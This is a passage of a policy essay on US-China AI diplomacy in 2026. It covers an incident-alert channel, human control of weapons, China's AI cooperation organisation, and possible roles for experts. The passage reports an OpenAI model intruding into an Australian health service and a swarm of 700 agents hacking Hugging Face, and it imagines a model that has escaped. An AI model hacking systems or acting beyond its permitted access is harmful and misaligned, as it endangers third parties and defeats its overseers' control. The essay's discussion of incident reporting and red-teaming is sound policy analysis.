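Experts had been suggesting something similar for two years. In September 2024 the IDAIS scientists, meeting in Venice, wanted national AI safety authorities to commit to incident reporting, among other preparations for an emergency. Castro's *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI* (2025), published in a Chinese state newspaper, proposed that cooperation begin with shared work on incidents. It cited the American and Soviet laboratories that worked together on nuclear safety while their governments were rivals. Early in September 2026 the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended that the coming talks establish a way to define urgent safety concerns.

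The dates fit, and Chinese and American experts had met many times, but earlier expert proposals are only weak evidence that experts were the source of the American proposal. An alert system is an obvious idea. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and every diplomat who deals with security knows about it. Suppose the chance that experts were the source was 30% before counting the earlier proposals. Such proposals would certainly exist if experts were the source, but they would still exist perhaps 90% of the time if experts were not, because so many people were writing about the subject. Finding them therefore raises the probability only to 32%.

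#### Changed minds and access

Some views changed between 2024 and 2026. Singer writes that concern about the most extreme risks is no longer one-sided. For example, the Shanghai AI Laboratory now runs its own tests for such risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said its results resembled his company's. This shift probably made the Chinese government more willing to accept an incident channel. It is less clear why the Chinese researchers changed their minds. Meetings with foreign colleagues may have helped, but the researchers could also have learned from testing increasingly capable models.

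No published memorandum, briefing or appointment connects an expert proposal to Bessent or He Lifeng. The day after Bessent announced the American proposal, Lim and Kok quoted Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, as saying that a working system would need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents, and emergency procedures. His answer shows that the centre had ideas ready, but not that it had passed them on beforehand.

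#### Rival causes

The 2026 hacking incidents are a more direct explanation for the channel for AI incidents. In June an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, though the company found no sign that it had reached individual patients' records. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These events can explain why talks on AI in general led to a channel for incidents, but not why the governments decided to talk, since their presidents had agreed on that in May.

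Company heads also asked for an alert system, but their public appeal came three days after Bessent announced his proposal, too late to have prompted it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to Roytburg, Amodei asked for a global alert system and Altman for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

AI companies may also have lobbied privately. On 7 September Reuters reported that Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and had suggested asking American and Chinese AI companies to "police themselves" and share information (Deccan Chronicle, *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026). A plan that gave companies so much responsibility was probably discussed with them first, although no published record confirms it. Thirteen days later Bessent was proposing alerts between governments.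 Either the plan had changed by then, or Reuters' source had described only part of it.

Asia Times (2026) summarises a further explanation from Chinese commentators, who said that Washington wanted talks because it feared Beijing was winning the AI race, especially after China signed up 28 partner countries in Shanghai on 17 July. The Shanghai signing cannot have been the original cause because it came after the May agreement, though it may have added to American interest.

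The governments would probably have set up some kind of channel even if no scientist had proposed one, because they feared cyberattacks, especially after the summer's incidents. Experts could still influence what the channel does, because the governments have left nearly all the details open.

### Human control of weapons

#### The sentence of 2024

The Lima statement matched an existing American policy. In October 2022 the Pentagon promised in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar promise. American experts may have influenced the original policy, but by the Lima meeting the request was official, and diplomats could make it themselves.

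China had taken a related position in December 2021. In a paper on military AI submitted to a United Nations conference, it wrote that states should keep the relevant weapons under human control. Yet it hesitated for months before accepting a joint sentence on nuclear weapons in November 2024. Unofficial dialogue, such as the one between Brookings and Tsinghua, may explain why it eventually agreed, as may a wish to end the Biden years with something cooperative.

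There is no public evidence that wording from such a dialogue reached the officials who wrote the Lima statement. The IDAIS red lines of March 2024 are an unlikely source, because none of them concerns who decides to launch a weapon.

The lack of evidence is only a weak reason to doubt that the dialogues had influence, since they offer deniability. Suppose there is a 30% chance that unofficial talks affected the Lima statement and, if they did, a 10% chance that proof would emerge within two years. Finding no proof in that time lowers the probability of an effect only to about 28%. That estimate reflects how little outsiders know about the talks, so supporters of the dialogues cannot use it as evidence of success.

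#### "Always under human control"

The source of Xi's wording is easier to trace. Roytburg observes that when Xi spoke of keeping AI "under human control" at the White House in September, he echoed speakers at the Security Council the day before. One of them was Yoshua Bengio, a founder of IDAIS.

But the phrase is much older. Under China's ethical norms for AI, published in September 2021, developers and users should ensure that AI is always under human control. The Chinese wording of that clause is identical to the wording in Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting. A national expert committee set up by the science ministry and chaired by Xue Lan of Tsinghua issued the norms. Xue later took part in IDAIS, which did not yet exist in 2021.

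This is the best available example of experts' wording that a leader later used in talks with the United States. But the experts were working on an official committee at home, not in a dialogue with foreigners. Ministry officials may also have written the phrase themselves or taken it from earlier Party documents. The phrase states a general principle about AI and doesn't commit anyone to a particular rule for weapons.

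#### What "involved" means

Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding is about weapons, but it is vague. He said that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. An officer who approves 600 targets in an hour, with six seconds for each, would still be involved. His wording leaves open what counts as a major operation, how much the officer has to know, and whether approval at the start covers everything that follows.

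It may also have required little change. The Pentagon has required since 2012 that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and China's 2021 paper took a similar position. Two governments that already accept a principle do not need scientists to persuade them of it, but they would need help turning it into a rule that an outsider could check. No one has announced such work.

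### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China is also building an institution without the United States. It proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and launched it there a year later. Roytburg counts 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Asia Times gives 28 partners, probably because it leaves out China.

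Beijing presents the organisation to developing countries as a way to share AI, so that a few American companies do not control it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan was criticising American chip controls, but the statement also reflects a wider fear that rules written by the leading countries will keep everyone else behind.

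It is unclear what role experts have in the organisation. Its members are governments, and China has not publicised a scientific panel like the one at the United Nations. If the organisation begins to write technical standards or advise its members on testing, it will probably draw on the Shanghai laboratories that belong to CnAISDA, because they are nearby and already do this work. That would let a few Chinese scientists advise many governments at once.

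The organisation offers much less for coordination between China and the West, since one side is missing from it. It could still make an agreement more useful once the two sides had reached one. For instance, if the United States and China agreed on a definition of a serious AI incident, the organisation could bring it to countries that use advanced models but do not build them.

### What the participants want

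The White House accepts bilateral talks but rejects international rules. In September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would oppose any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before meeting Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ", meaning the Justice Department. He has said that new restrictions could cause the United States to lose its lead, and Bessent argues that the lead is itself the best protection against dangerous Chinese models. There is some logic in this, because a world body's rules could slow American companies, which would have to obey them, more than competitors elsewhere. But the position has softened, and by November Trump was calling minimal limits a good thing and speaking of joint rules.

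According to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan 2026), Xi said in Washington that China wants continued dialogue, human control of AI, and joint action against its misuse. China also opposes measures that could stop it catching up, and rejects as groundless the American accusation that Chinese companies are copying the output of American models. American officials can reasonably wonder whether China talks about safety to get chips, and Chinese officials can reasonably wonder whether the United States does so to deny them.

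The Carnegie Endowment's specialists want technical exchanges with modest aims. Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the two would share some of what they learned about threats and testing. He treats binding agreements as a bonus. Some shared knowledge would make the other side's models more capable as well as safer, so he proposes weighing the two effects in each case. He thinks a method that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary.

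Sheehan also answers the objection that officials may lie. When a Chinese official says that his country takes a risk seriously, Americans don't have to take his word for it. In a long technical conversation, they can find out whether he and his colleagues have thought about the risk, which is harder to fake. They can learn what the other side understands this way, but not what it will do.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, prefers talks without commitments. The argument for this is that talks take little effort and are easy to stop, while a promise that nobody can verify might restrain only the government that keeps it. But an incident channel does need a commitment, at least to answer the phone. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after the embassy bombing in 1999.

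The companies disagree among themselves. Amodei wants governments to start with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then build ways to verify one another's promises. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, worries more about a few companies and countries controlling the technology. He told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, his staff couldn't use closed American models for defence because of the models' safeguards, so they used an open Chinese one.

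### Where experts could be useful now

Xinhua reports that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for relations between their countries. Officials are most likely to be working on the texts of that plan and the incident channel. Experts can contribute during drafting if either government asks them or if they can get a short paper to the right deputy.

| Expert task | Official work it fits | Who could do it | Main obstacle |
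|---|---|---|---|
| Defining incidents | The alert channel agreed in September | Unofficial dialogues, with engineers from AI companies | Each government may prefer to decide case by case |
| Shared tests | The comparison of testing methods that Bessent expected | The American and British testing institutes and members of CnAISDA | Tests can teach people how to build what they test for |
| Verification methods | None yet | Universities and independent laboratories | No agreement requires them |

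#### Defining incidents

In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

The wording of the rule would determine which of the summer's incidents had to be reported. Bessent has described the channel as a way for a government to report a serious incident involving its own models. Under that rule, the United States would have had to tell China about the attack on Hugging Face. If the rule covered only incidents that threaten the other country's security, as his first proposal in September might suggest, the United States could have said nothing, because no Chinese network is known to have been harmed. The Australian case is even harder to classify, since the intrusion affected a third country and apparently did little damage.

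The threshold also determines whether anyone reads the alerts. Suppose a country's AI companies record 1,000 unexpected actions by their models each year, and ten of these reach computers abroad. Reporting all 1,000 would mean about nineteen alerts a week, 99% of them irrelevant to the other government. Reporting only the ten would mean less than one alert a month, but would miss a model that had escaped and not yet reached computers abroad.

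Engineers, unlike officials, can estimate such numbers from company records. Company participation is therefore important, and Manoj Harjani, a Singaporean researcher whom Lim and Kok interviewed, sees its absence as a serious gap. Companies have a reason to keep embarrassing incidents secret, so a government would need its own power to demand the information before it could promise to share it.

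#### Shared tests

Bessent's interest in comparing test methods gives specialists a second chance to contribute, and in this area both countries have people who do the testing. Singer suggests discussing how to organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. He would bar both sides from revealing the prompts that extract sensitive data or sharing specialised biological knowledge. He also wants the American government to prepare with the AI companies, which know their own models best.

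A cautious first exercise could use an older open-weight model that both sides can already download. The two sides would test it separately for the same ability, then compare results. This would show whether their measurements agree without revealing secrets about either side's newest system.

#### Verification

No government is currently asking for research on verification. The nuclear statement, the incident channel and the Shenzhen understanding all work without inspections, and nobody outside an army can tell whether an officer or a program chose a target. The seismologists of the Group of Scientific Experts were in a similar position in 1976, twenty years before a complete test ban, but they had a mandate from governments to prepare for one. AI researchers who want to build verification methods will have to begin with money from universities and foundations, with no assurance that either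 government will ever ask for the results.
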